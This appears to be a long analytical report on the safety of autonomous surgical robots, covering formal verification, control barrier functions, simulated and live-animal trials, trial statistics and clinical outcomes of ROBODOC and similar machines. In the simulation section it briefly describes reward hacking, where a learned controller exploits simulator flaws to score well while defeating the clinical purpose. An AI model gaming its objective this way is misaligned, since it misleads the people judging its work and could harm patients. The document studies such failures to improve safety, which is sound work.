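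The proof covers the algorithm's design but not the finished program. The model also simplifies how the robot responds to the surgeon's force, and it treats the tool's measured position as exact. If the patient's head moved after registration, the proof would still be correct, but the planes would be in the wrong place.

### Checking learned controllers

Unlike the skull-base robot, a learned controller has no written rules to inspect, but it is still a calculation that turns inputs into a choice of movement. Verification software can analyze a range of inputs at once and calculate limits on the controller's possible outputs. If every output within those limits is safe, the controller is safe for every input in the range. If the result is unclear, the software splits the input range into smaller pieces and checks each one.

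In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Pore, Corsi and colleagues used this method on a simulated robot that lifts fat away from a kidney to expose a tumour. They trained one controller with penalties for touching organs or leaving a safe workspace, and another without. They then calculated the share of possible inputs for which each controller could break a safety limit. This share averaged 3.07% with penalties and 27.02% without. The penalties had almost no effect on how well the robot exposed the tumour.

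Although the average was 3.07%, all the violations came from two of the 11 limits, and the controller broke the one on the side nearest the spine for 24.4% of inputs. Training a robot to avoid one hazard can also make another worse. A controller trained with penalties for only three limits never broke those three, but it broke a different one for every input checked, while the controller trained without any penalties broke that same limit for 29.8% of inputs.

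Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of breaking a limit. This would be true if all inputs were equally likely, but a robot could receive inputs from the unsafe 3% for most of an operation. The researchers partly addressed this with 1,000 simulated attempts, in which the controller rarely encountered unsafe inputs.

Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, checked controllers that steer a camera through a simulated colon. They compared standard training with a constrained method that limits contact with the colon wall, and selected 300 successful controllers from each. Both methods produced controllers that reached the end of every test colon, so success rates alone showed no safety problem.

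The team then checked four rules, one for each side of the image. If one side is very bright, which suggests that the wall is close, the controller must not steer that way. All 300 standard controllers broke the rule for the top of the image, so none satisfied all four. Three of the 300 constrained controllers did. In one case, changing the brightness of one part of the image by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, turned a safe response into an unsafe one.

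A developer could use this method by training many controllers and keeping only the few that pass. But the guarantee covers only the rules the team wrote. To keep the calculation manageable, the team reduced each image to 16 brightness values. They counted values of 0.8 and above as close to the wall and values up to 0.6 as clear, so the rules don't cover images with values in between. Brightness is also an imperfect measure of distance. If dark fluid covered a nearby wall, the rule for nearby walls might not apply, and a controller that had passed the check could steer into the wall.

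### Control barrier functions

Engineers can also leave the learned controller as it is and restrict the movements it can make. A control barrier function is a quantity that stays positive as long as the robot is safe, such as the distance to a vessel minus a safety margin. If this quantity is *h*, the basic rule is

approach speed ≤ *α* × *h*

where *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The speed limit falls as the tool gets closer and reaches zero at the margin. If the tool always moves at the limit, *h* shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so the tool never crosses the margin.

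A program called a safety filter applies the rule. If the controller proposes a movement that breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted movement. Engineers then need to verify only the filter, not the controller.

Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, simulated a robot that cuts around early tumours in the digestive tract. They deliberately placed some points of the planned path inside the forbidden zones around the tumours. In all three scenarios, the filter moved the robot off the planned path and kept it outside those zones. A higher *α* let the robot get closer to the zones, but Kim and colleagues warn that too high a value can break the guarantee, because the motors may not slow down quickly enough to follow the falling speed limit.

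Kim and colleagues overlook Kouskoulas and colleagues' proof when they write that virtual fixtures lack formal safety guarantees. Their own guarantee also has gaps, because the simulated robot received the exact position and size of each tumour in advance and the simulation left out the forces between the blade and the tissue. *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot*, a student project from Aalborg University in Denmark, describes barrier controllers running on a first-generation da Vinci. Its examples include a virtual fixture for a beating heart.

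### When the distance is wrong

A real robot has only a measured distance, so the rule needs an allowance for sensing error. In this example, the margin is 2 mm and *α* is 2 per second:

approach speed ≤ 2 × (measured distance − 2 mm − assumed error)

If the measured distance to a vessel is 6 mm and the engineers assume an error of at most 3 mm, the speed limit is 2 × (6 − 2 − 3) = 2 mm per second. The robot can keep approaching, more and more slowly, until the measured distance is 5 mm. The table shows what happens if the sensor overestimates the distance by different amounts.

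| Actual error | True distance at the start | Closest the tool can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 6 mm | 5 mm |
| 3 mm | 3 mm | 2 mm |
| 5 mm | 1 mm | 0 mm |
| 6 mm | 0 mm | Already touching the vessel |

With an error of 5 mm, the tool is only 1 mm from the vessel, but the filter still allows it to approach at 2 mm per second. The tool can therefore reach the vessel wall without breaking the rule. The proof is mathematically correct, but it does not protect the vessel in this case because the error is larger than the proof assumed.

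An error of this size is realistic for a single-lens camera. The rule also assumes that the vessel stays still. If breathing moves the vessel towards the blade at 10 mm per second, limiting the blade's speed can't keep them apart. The robot would have to measure the vessel's movement and pull back.

A proof therefore leaves engineers to check its assumptions about sensing. They have to ask whether the sensed distance could be wrong by more than 3 mm, rather than whether the robot could cut the vessel. This is progress because they can investigate the narrower question with measurements, but these would have to come from live, bleeding tissue, and such measurements are scarce.

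### Allowing for unknown errors

The simplest response is to assume a larger error. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) describes how to build the worst-case error of learned sensing software into the barrier, and relates that error to how densely the available data cover the situation.

A larger allowance for sensor error makes the robot less useful. If the engineers in the example assumed an error of 5 mm, the robot would have to stop at a measured distance of 7 mm. It could not treat anything closer to the vessel, even when the sensor was perfectly accurate, and surgeons often have to work closer. A larger allowance can also be too small. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) points out that the error can far exceed a fixed bound when the sensing software receives inputs unlike its training data.

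Yun and Azizan instead estimate the error while the robot is working. One version runs several neural networks on the same input and measures how much their answers differ. Tests on familiar data show how large the error can be for a given amount of disagreement. If the largest error in these tests was 3 mm per unit of disagreement, two units would give an allowance of 6 mm. The filter therefore becomes stricter as disagreement increases.

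This kept a simulated car and a simulated four-legged robot safe in unfamiliar conditions, but Yun and Azizan present the result as experimental evidence, not a proof. Running several networks takes more computing power, although they also tested a cheaper method that needs only one. More seriously, the networks can all give the same wrong answer. When Yun and Azizan set the size of the allowance, they removed unusual cases, including some where the software had a significant error but showed almost no uncertainty. Keeping those cases would have made the robot too cautious to be useful. Such mistakes are among the most dangerous in surgery, because nothing warns the robot or the surgeon.

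A sudden increase in the allowance can create a hazard. In the worked example, an allowance of 6 mm would give a speed limit of 2 × (6 − 2 − 6) = −4 mm per second, so the robot would have to retreat at 4 mm per second or more. Pulling back could tear any tissue the instrument was holding.

A robot can also stop, or switch to a simpler backup controller, when its input looks unfamiliar. Yun and Azizan note that this can fail if the robot reacts too late. Stopping can also be unsafe in surgery, because a bleeding vessel keeps bleeding and breathing can push tissue against a motionless blade. Frequent false alarms would interrupt the operation and might lead the surgeon to ignore a real one.

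Some developers let the robot act only in short steps that a person approves. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich et al., 2026) describes a robot that removes tumours from artificial kidneys. Its designers avoided using a single learned controller for the whole task because it can't guarantee that the next state will be safe. Learned software estimates the anatomy, but a fixed sequence of 15 states determines what the robot does next. The robot takes a new image before each deeper cut and waits for a supervisor to approve the plan. An assistant can also disable the robot's external control and disconnect the cutting tool's power.

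Kilmer and colleagues chose to have a supervisor approve the plan in advance because a cut into a tumour often goes unnoticed until laboratory results arrive hours or days later, when it may be too late to correct. The checks take time and require the supervisor's attention throughout. They are also weakest during the deepest cuts, when surrounding tissue hides the tumour. The supervisor then has to judge the plan largely from the software's own estimate of the tumour's position, so an error in that estimate could make an unsafe cut look safe.

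## Trials in simulation, on removed organs and in live animals

Hazard analyses and proofs depend on assumptions about how tissue looks and behaves, and developers need trials to test those assumptions. Trials usually begin in simulation, then move to phantoms or removed organs, and finally to live animals. The later stages are closer to a real operation but cost more to repeat, so trials tend to get smaller as they become more realistic.

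### Simulated operating rooms

In November 2026, the computer scientist Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University described how his team simulates a robot's work in a digital copy of an operating room. According to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026), the researchers build this three-dimensional copy from recordings of the real room. They can generate the view from any position, including what the robot's cameras would show at each point in the task. This lets them test a controller on many variations of a scene without booking a room or interrupting care.

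In Unberath's example, a humanoid robot had to clear away bottles and other objects left after a procedure. The team tried variations of the task in simulation, chose one version of the controller and ran it on a physical robot in a mock operating room. A demonstration like this illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well the simulation predicts what the robot will do.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a simulator that uses a learned model to generate video of what the camera would show after each movement of a da Vinci research robot. To test how well the simulator predicts real performance, the researchers ran a controller for gallbladder surgery in the generated video and on the real robot, with three trials of each of three tasks. The success rates in the two settings were almost identical.

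With three trials per task, however, the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so a close match could easily be luck. Scoring also required judgement, because generated video can show physically impossible events, and the researchers counted these as failures only when they seemed to represent a bad movement by the robot.

The simulator may be more useful for finding failures than for predicting how often they occur. In some simulated runs the scissors missed the duct, and in others the robot gripped and cut the wrong tube. Developers can investigate such failures before any animal is at risk.

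Success in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found only seven studies that tested the same controller both in simulation and on a real robot, on tasks such as lifting tissue, cutting and steering a guidewire. Success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. In the studies that measured position error, the average differed by at most 0.61 mm between the two settings. A simulator can therefore predict where the instrument goes and still be wrong about whether the task succeeds. For example, a gripper can reach the right spot and then lose its hold on wet tissue.

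A learned controller can also exploit flaws in a simulator. If simulated tissue never tears, rewarding a robot for lifting it out of the way will not teach it to pull gently. The review calls this kind of problem reward hacking, meaning that the software scores well in a way that defeats the clinical purpose.

Most of the seven studies tried to narrow the gap by varying the simulation at random or by making its images more realistic. Random variation might cover the lighting and the texture and stiffness of the tissue. If the variation is wide enough, the real scene may fall within the range the controller trained on, but developers can include only the properties they think to vary. The approach has had some success. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) cites earlier work in which controllers trained in a simulator carried out assisting subtasks in living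 subjects.

### Distribution shift

The gap between simulation and reality is one form of distribution shift. Others arise when a robot moves from removed organs to live ones, from pigs to people, or from one hospital to another.

A test score is an average over the cases in the test, so it can change even if the controller stays the same. Suppose a controller succeeds on 98% of ordinary gallbladders but only 40% of badly inflamed ones. If 2% of the test cases are inflamed, its score is

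0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 97%

In a hospital where 30% of the patients have inflamed gallbladders, the same controller would score

0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 40% ≈ 81%

These figures are invented, but they show why a developer needs to know the success rate for each type of case and how common each type is. The developer can't do this calculation if the test included no inflamed gallbladders.

A learned controller's own mistakes can also shift conditions away from those it was trained on. In imitation learning, software learns from recordings to copy experts, who rarely let an instrument drift far from where it should be. If the robot drifts by a few millimetres, its camera shows a view that appears in few of the recordings, so its next movement is likely to take it further off course.

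The reliability of each step matters more in long procedures. If each of 17 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds only 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 84% of the time. A developer can make each step more reliable or teach the robot to recover when a step goes wrong.

### Sewing bowel in live pigs

The best-documented animal trials of autonomous soft-tissue surgery are those of STAR, a research robot that sews two cut ends of intestine together.

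Shademan and colleagues (2016), in *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery*, reported that STAR produced better results than expert surgeons, both on removed pig tissue and in living pigs. However, Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016) quotes the researchers as finding no significant difference in misplaced needles between STAR and the other techniques.

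The 2016 trial left out much of what makes bowel surgery difficult. The team held the bowel still outside the body, and the software did not account for breathing (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022, *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*). The operator had to monitor every part of each stitch, and only 57.8% of the stitches needed no adjustment.

Saeidi and colleagues then rebuilt STAR for keyhole surgery, with the bowel inside the abdomen. The newer version works as follows:

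1. The team hangs the bowel from temporary stitches and attaches fluorescent markers to its corners.
2. STAR waits for the pause between breaths, scans the surface and generates two stitching plans. It discards any plan in which its tool would hit the tissue.
3. The operator chooses a plan.
4. STAR places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
5. STAR scans the bowel again. If the tissue has moved by more than 3 mm, it alerts the operator to start a new plan. Otherwise it suggests continuing with the old one.

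If a stitch missed one of the two layers, the operator, rather than STAR itself, corrected it by shifting the tool slightly and repeating the stitch. The table compares the results on artificial bowel with those in live pigs.

| | Artificial bowel | Live pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Joins completed | 5 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 86 |
| Stitches placed correctly at the first attempt | 83% | 66% |
| Average correction by the operator | 3.1 mm | 3.9 mm |
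| Largest correction | 6.0 mm | 8.2 mm |
| Average time per join | 55 minutes | 62 minutes |

The share of stitches that needed correcting doubled in live pigs, from 17% to 34%, even though the researchers had added precautions. The operator fine-tuned the robot's starting position and approved each firing of the needle, and the robot had stricter speed limits.

Saeidi and colleagues attribute the extra corrections to problems that don't arise with artificial bowel. The pigs differed in size, which affected how well the tools could reach. The temporary stitches pulled on flexible skin, gas leaked from the abdomen, and swollen tissue sometimes didn't fit in the tool's jaws. The share of stitches that needed correcting ranged from 17% in one pig to 46% in another, so one animal's results would have been a poor predictor of another's.

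In this trial, the robot mostly avoided breathing motion by acting during the pauses. The software that detected these pauses was right in 90% of 60 samples from the live operations. This approach may not work everywhere. In *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, Kuzmych, Lococo and colleagues (2026) call STAR the most advanced preclinical example of autonomy, but expect breathing, shifting organs and the nearby great vessels to delay autonomy in the chest.

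Saeidi and colleagues state in their abstract that STAR outperformed expert surgeons on artificial bowel and that they replicated this result in live animals. The first claim has reasonable support. STAR needed 0.17 corrections per stitch, compared with 0.44 for surgeons using a da Vinci and 1.03 for surgeons using ordinary keyhole instruments, and it spaced its stitches more evenly. However, it was slower than the da Vinci surgeons, who took 32 minutes.

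The second part is based on a comparison with one pig that a surgeon operated on by hand. The surgeon repositioned the needle for 9 of 21 stitches, a slightly higher rate than STAR's, and finished in 26 minutes. The researchers limited the number of animals for ethical reasons, but one operation isn't enough to show how surgeons usually perform.

The strength of the joins is also less reassuring than their average. After a week, the researchers removed the healed bowel and raised the pressure inside it to a maximum of 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi). The surgeon's join and two of STAR's withstood the full pressure. STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12 psi, less than a fifth of that pressure. Saeidi and colleagues report STAR's average of 0.69 psi, describe it as consistent with their earlier work, and conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons in making leak-free joins. That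 conclusion has little support when two of the four joins were weak, though this doesn't prove that the robot sews badly. Under the microscope, STAR's joins had healed about as well as the surgeon's.

People also prepared the bowel and positioned it where the robot could see and reach it, and Saeidi and colleagues acknowledge that the robot depends on this. The markers are another obstacle to use in patients, because it would be hard to get them approved for long-term implantation. The team tested software that finds the corners of the bowel without markers, but only on 25 images of one artificial bowel, taken from the same 45-second video as the training images.

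### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), on a longer sequence. SRT-H controls a da Vinci research robot as it clips and cuts the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, a phase of gallbladder removal that the researchers divided into 17 steps.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how the controller's two learned models work together. Every three seconds, the first model, a planner, uses the five latest camera images to produce an instruction in words, such as "grab gallbladder". It also predicts whether the robot needs to correct itself and, if so, what correction to make, such as moving its right arm to the right. The second model combines the instruction with images from the main camera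 and two small cameras on the robot's wrists to generate roughly the next two seconds of movement.

The team trained the robot on about 17 hours of recordings from 34 gallbladders removed from pigs. To prepare the robot for its own mistakes, they deliberately put it in bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how a person would recover. This addresses the kind of distribution shift that occurs when a robot drifts from the expert's path.

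Kim, Chen and colleagues then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 steps on each, which they describe as operating "fully autonomously without human intervention". People still loaded new clips and swapped the clipping and cutting tools when the robot paused, as a nurse would in an operating room.

The robot achieved its perfect score despite making many mistakes, which it corrected. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, or almost 50 times in eight procedures. In examples on the *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier overshoots its target, the gripper misses the gallbladder, and the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the planner redirects it to one.

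In all these examples the robot could still correct the mistake, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong duct. The planner predicted the next step with 97% accuracy and the need for a correction with 95% accuracy, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. It issues a new instruction every three seconds, so it can often replace a bad one before any harm is done, unless the blades have already closed.

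The trial left out bleeding, breathing and the rest of the body. The robot coped when the researchers changed its starting position and added red dye to imitate blood, although its training had not included the dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. That is evidence of some tolerance to a change in colour, but a cut artery keeps bleeding and can hide the duct completely. Eight pig organs also can't include much of the scarring and unusual anatomy that surgeons encounter in patients.

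Kim, Chen and colleagues made a preliminary comparison between the robot and an expert surgeon. The robot moved less and its movements were smoother, but it took about 41% longer. The researchers had altered the instruments so that neither the surgeon nor the robot clipped or cut, which allowed both to use the same tissue. The comparison therefore did not test how well the clips placed by either would hold.

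### Learned controllers in live animals

In the same November 2026 talk, Unberath showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig, according to Health Data Management. This would be a natural next step after SRT-H. But the researchers do not appear to have published a paper on it, so outsiders can't tell how many animals they used, how often a person stepped in, or whether any attempts failed.

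*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* describes a device that surgeons attach to their ordinary handheld instruments to record their movements. The researchers trained a controller on 849 of these recordings from live animals. A robot, sharing control with a person, then removed the appendix from four live rabbits with its electric cutting tool switched on.

The robot completed three of the four operations. A safety limit on its joint movements stopped the fourth. The robot failed to finish that task, but the safeguard worked, provided that stopping left the rabbit unharmed.

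The researchers also tried training the controller on removed organs first, but this changed none of its decisions in live animals. Tests on removed organs can still reveal faults, but this finding, from one small project, suggests that training on them may add little once recordings from live surgery are available. Developers therefore can't assume that success on removed organs predicts success in a living body.

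### Cutting out an artificial tumour

Removing a tumour is also difficult because the tumour disappears from view. According to Kilmer and colleagues, only three studies before the kidney study of September 2026 described robots that autonomously removed a whole tumour-like mass, and each avoided the hardest part. One robot peeled a rubber tumour off a silicone pad without removing a margin around it. Another cut blocks of a set depth from pig tongues that contained no tumour. The third cleared blocked airways to relieve symptoms, so it could leave some of the tumour behind.

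Kilmer and colleagues wanted their robot to remove the tumour with a 6 mm layer of healthy tissue on all sides. They used scans of four patients to mould artificial kidneys from hydrogel, a water-based material that conducts electricity. For each kidney, they simulated more than 10,000 ways it might look partway through the operation, varying the cuts and the amount of pulling. They trained software on these simulations to estimate the hidden tumour's position from the visible surface.

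The robot removed eight tumours in 77 cuts and left no tumour at the edge of any specimen. The margin averaged 6.6 mm, but the narrowest margin in each specimen averaged 2.2 mm, so in places the cuts came much closer to the tumour than planned.

In four further attempts, the robot took only one image, at the start, and assumed that the tumour kept its shape and moved with the gripper. It punctured the tumour three times, and the researchers stopped the fourth attempt because the tool came too close. All eight attempts with updated images had succeeded. Although the trial was small, such a complete split between the two methods would occur by chance only about once in 500 times if updating made no difference.

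The test conditions favoured the robot in other ways. The artificial kidneys had no blood flow and did not move with breathing. The team glued each one to a holder and removed smoke with an extractor. The simulations used stiffness values published for this type of hydrogel, but nobody would know the stiffness of a patient's kidney so well. Removed pig kidneys would have been less useful for these tests, because they collapse without blood pressure and can hold only small artificial tumours.

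The supervisor approved each plan in advance, but the robot could not recover once a cut had entered the tumour. It cut at 2 mm per second, which Kilmer and colleagues say gives the supervisor about three seconds to react before the blade crosses a 6 mm margin. Where the margin was 2.2 mm, the supervisor would have had about one second.

### What eight successes can show

SRT-H and the kidney robot each succeeded eight times out of eight. This doesn't mean that either has a failure rate of zero. If a robot fails in a share *p* of operations, and the operations are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is

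(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A robot that fails in one operation out of ten would still complete eight in a row 43% of the time. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For eight successes, this gives 31%. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all eight. The calculation for the rabbits is slightly different because it includes one failure.

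| Trial | Completed | Highest compatible failure rate (95% confidence, one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| STAR, live pigs | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| SRT-H, removed gallbladders | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| Kidney robot with updated images, hydrogel | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| Appendix removal, live rabbits | 3 of 4 | 75% |

These are upper limits, so the true rates could be far lower. The limits also depend on what counts as a failure. STAR finished all four joins, but its limit rises from 53% to 90% if the two that gave way at low pressure count as failures.

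Counting steps instead of operations doesn't lower the upper limit on the failure rate per operation. SRT-H completed 136 steps (17 in each of 8 operations), which puts an upper limit of about 2.2% on the failure rate per step. Over 17 steps, that compounds to the same 31% per operation. Steps on the same organ are also not independent, because an awkwardly shaped duct can make several of them difficult. STAR's 86 stitches are not independent either, since they came from only four pigs.

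Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a single failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Dividing three by the target rate gives roughly the number of failure-free trials needed. If one trial fails, the 1% target takes 473 trials.

According to a figure cited in the kidney study by Kilmer and colleagues, surgeons leave tumour at the edge of the cut in 5.5% of operations. A robot with the same rate would have had a 64% chance of eight clean results in a row. It would take 53 in a row to show that the robot did better. Even then, the robot's results would come from scans of hydrogel, while the surgeons' rate comes from checking tissue for cancer cells under a microscope.

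The trials also have to resemble the operations the robot is intended for. If 5% of patients have an unusual arrangement of ducts, a trial of 299 patients would include about 15 of them, and 15 successes would only show that the failure rate in this group is below 18%. A trial of eight patients would have a 66% chance of including none. If the software is changed after the trial, the old results may not apply to the new version.

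Thousands of live-animal trials are unrealistic, so developers will be tempted to run most trials in simulation. But 2,995 simulated operations without a failure only show that the robot rarely fails in the simulator. In the few published comparisons, real and simulated success rates differed by up to 50 percentage points, so simulated results are weak evidence of a 0.1% failure rate in patients. Simulation is better suited to finding conditions in which a robot fails, which researchers can then test in their limited physical trials.

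### Programmed and learned controllers

STAR's engineers programmed an explicit model of the task, with rules for when to plan, stitch and stop, while SRT-H learned its movements from recordings. According to Healthcare in Europe, Axel Krieger, who worked on both robots, compares STAR to a car on a carefully mapped route and SRT-H to one that can handle any road.

The main argument for programming is that engineers can predict what the robot will do. They can read the rule that makes STAR call for a new plan after 3 mm of movement, test it at 2.9 and 3.1 mm, and change it if it is wrong. Unberath argues that testers can judge a machine with a fixed plan partly by how accurately and consistently it follows that plan, but that if the machine chooses its own movements, they must also test it across the range of anatomy and situations in which it will do so.

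Kilmer and colleagues add that learned controllers like SRT-H rely on detecting an error and then correcting it, which doesn't help when a cut into a tumour goes undetected.

The argument for learned systems is that tissue varies in more ways than engineers can write rules for. STAR needed markers, a special camera and carefully positioned bowel, and it still missed a third of its stitches on the first attempt in live pigs. SRT-H used ordinary colour video without markers and recovered from its own mistakes. Its developers argue that no learned system will be free of errors, so building robots that can recover from small errors makes more sense than trying to eliminate them all. A learned system might also be easier to adapt to a new operation, since it would need new recordings instead of new rules, though SRT-H has so far done only one phase of one procedure.

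SRT-H is also less opaque than many learned controllers because its planner gives instructions in plain language. A supervisor can read what the robot is about to attempt and correct it with a spoken command. This helps more when the planner picks the wrong step than when the second model carries out a correct instruction badly, because the instruction doesn't specify exactly where the blades will go.

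No published trial has compared the two approaches on the same task. STAR sewed bowel in live animals and SRT-H clipped ducts in removed organs, so the difference between STAR's 66% of stitches and SRT-H's 100% of procedures doesn't show which design is safer. SRT-H's figure also includes procedures in which the robot corrected its own mistakes, while STAR's includes only stitches that succeeded on the first attempt.

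Predictability is valuable only if the robot's information is correct. The kidney robot that relied on a single image moved exactly as programmed, but it punctured three tumours because they were no longer at the positions its software was using.

Most recent robots combine the two approaches. STAR uses a learned model to detect breathing, and the kidney robot uses one to locate the tumour. Lu and colleagues used fixed rules to restrict the movements that a learned controller for knee surgery could choose. For example, the controller can't issue a command to cut until it has issued a valid command to align the blade. This rule keeps the steps in order, but the controller can still align the blade with the wrong place.

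It makes sense to divide the work by whether a mistake can be undone. A learned controller could grasp and lift tissue, since the robot can usually let go and try again, though it would still need a limit on force. Before the robot closes a clip or makes a cut, a separate programmed check could confirm the duct's position and require the surgeon's approval. Trials so far support parts of this design, but none has tested such a check during active bleeding in a live animal.

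## Clinical studies and incident reports from robots in use

Surgeons have operated on patients with robots that cut by themselves since 1992, when the bone mill ROBODOC entered clinical use. Clinical studies follow a known number of patients, so they can give complication rates for these machines. Regulators also collect incident reports that a device malfunctioned or may have harmed a patient. These reports come from far more operations than any study could follow, but they leave out operations that went well, so they can't give complication rates on their own.

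### What the robots do and what they leave to the surgeon

The five machines below all carry out part of a procedure on patients. Lee and colleagues describe the first four, and Agler describes the Maestro.

| Machine | What it senses | What it does itself | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSolution One (formerly ROBODOC) | The position of the bone, matched to a CT scan | Proposes a cutting path and mills the bone | Approves the plan, exposes the bone, watches the cutter and fits the implant |
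| AquaBeam | Ultrasound and camera images of the prostate | Moves a water jet through the mapped tissue | Draws the map, positions the probes, watches and stops the bleeding |
| Mona Lisa 2.0 | Images of the prostate | Proposes biopsy points and positions the needle guide and depth stop | Adjusts the plan and inserts the needle |
| ARTAS iX | Camera images of hair follicles | Tracks each follicle and lines up the harvesting tool | Chooses the area and supervises |
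| Maestro | The surgical camera's image | Moves the camera to keep one instrument centred | Chooses the instrument and does all the operating |

The bone mill and the water jet both remove tissue permanently, and researchers have compared each with manual surgery in randomised trials.

The other three robots are less likely to cause a serious wound, and their errors might not appear in a list of complications. If the Mona Lisa's guide is a few millimetres off, the needle may sample healthy tissue beside a tumour, and a doctor may wrongly tell the patient that he has no cancer. To detect this, researchers would have to look for cancers that the biopsy missed. For the ARTAS, a useful measure is the share of follicles that the tool damages during harvesting. The Maestro doesn't cut anything, but if it follows the wrong instrument, the surgeon could lose sight of a bleeding vessel.

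According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA cleared its first surgical robot, a camera holder called AESOP, in 1993. Unlike the Maestro, AESOP needed the surgeon to tell it where to go.

### Early trials of hip milling

In a hip replacement, the surgeon fixes a metal stem in the hollow of the thigh bone and a cup in the pelvis. Surgeons traditionally shape the hollow with a hand rasp. The ROBODOC robot mills the hollow according to a plan, but the surgeon still places the cup by hand.

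Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients to ROBODOC or to manual surgery and followed them for two years.

| | ROBODOC | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Switched to manual surgery after the system failed | 13 | – |
| Average length of operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length afterwards | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average sideways tilt of the stem | 0.34° | 0.84° |
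| Patients whose new hip dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or a marked limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot positioned the stem more accurately, but patients in the robotic group were almost five times as likely to dislocate the new hip. During every repeat operation, surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip during walking. Honl and colleagues believe that muscle damage caused the extra dislocations. The damage could have come from the robot's cutter or from the way surgeons exposed the bone for it. Measurements of how well the robot shaped the bone would not have revealed the damage.

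The robot's dislocation rate excludes the 13 patients whose surgeons had to finish by hand. This weakens the comparison, because those patients may have differed from the rest. But even if none of the 13 dislocated a hip, the rate would be 11 in 74 (15%), about four times the manual rate.

Patients in the robot group scored better on some measures of hip function during the first year, but the difference had disappeared by two years. *A comparison between robotic-assisted and manual implantation of cementless total hip arthroplasty* reports a similar pattern in 75 robot-milled and 71 hand-rasped hips. The milled hips scored slightly better at two and three years, but not significantly better at five. Researchers have found no lower risk of loosening or repeat surgery with milling, even after ten years.

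Robotic milling may prevent the fractures that can occur when surgeons hammer a rasp into the bone. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* cites a ROBODOC study in which the hand-rasped group had five such fractures, all in women. The difference between the groups was statistically significant.

*Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy* combined randomised trials and found markedly more dislocations, and more repeat surgery for unstable hips, with robots than with manual surgery. All the robots in those trials milled only the thigh bone, and surgeons have largely stopped using them. The analysis found no randomised trials of newer hip robots.

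Results with later robots look much better. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty* describes a comparison of more than 16,000 matched patients in which 0.09% of the robot group and 0.39% of the manual group returned to hospital with a dislocation. The comparison was not randomized, so the robot group may have had more experienced surgeons or healthier patients. However, in *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, 93% of the delegates agreed that robots do not significantly reduce dislocations.

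These later results also provide little evidence about the safety of autonomous milling. With a robot such as the Mako, the surgeon moves the cutter, so a low dislocation rate doesn't show that robots that cut by themselves have become safer.

### Knee replacement

*Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022) reviews 21 studies of robotic knee replacement. It separates "active" robots, which cut by themselves, from "semi-active" ones, which the surgeon drives. The only reports of surgeons abandoning the robot partway through an operation involved active robots, in 26 of 201 patients (13%) across three studies.

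Twenty-two of those cases come from one study of ROBODOC. Surgeons gave up during planning in two cases, after the patient was under anaesthesia in five, after exposing the knee in five, and after milling had begun in ten. The study is listed with 62 patients in one of the review's tables, but the percentages in another table are consistent with 100, and the total of 201 is correct only if there were 100.

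At a clinic in Frankfurt, surgeons switched to manual surgery in five of their first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements, according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*. *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty* reports that the rate of such switches ranges from 1% to 22% across the literature, and that some early cases happened because surgeons were still learning the system.

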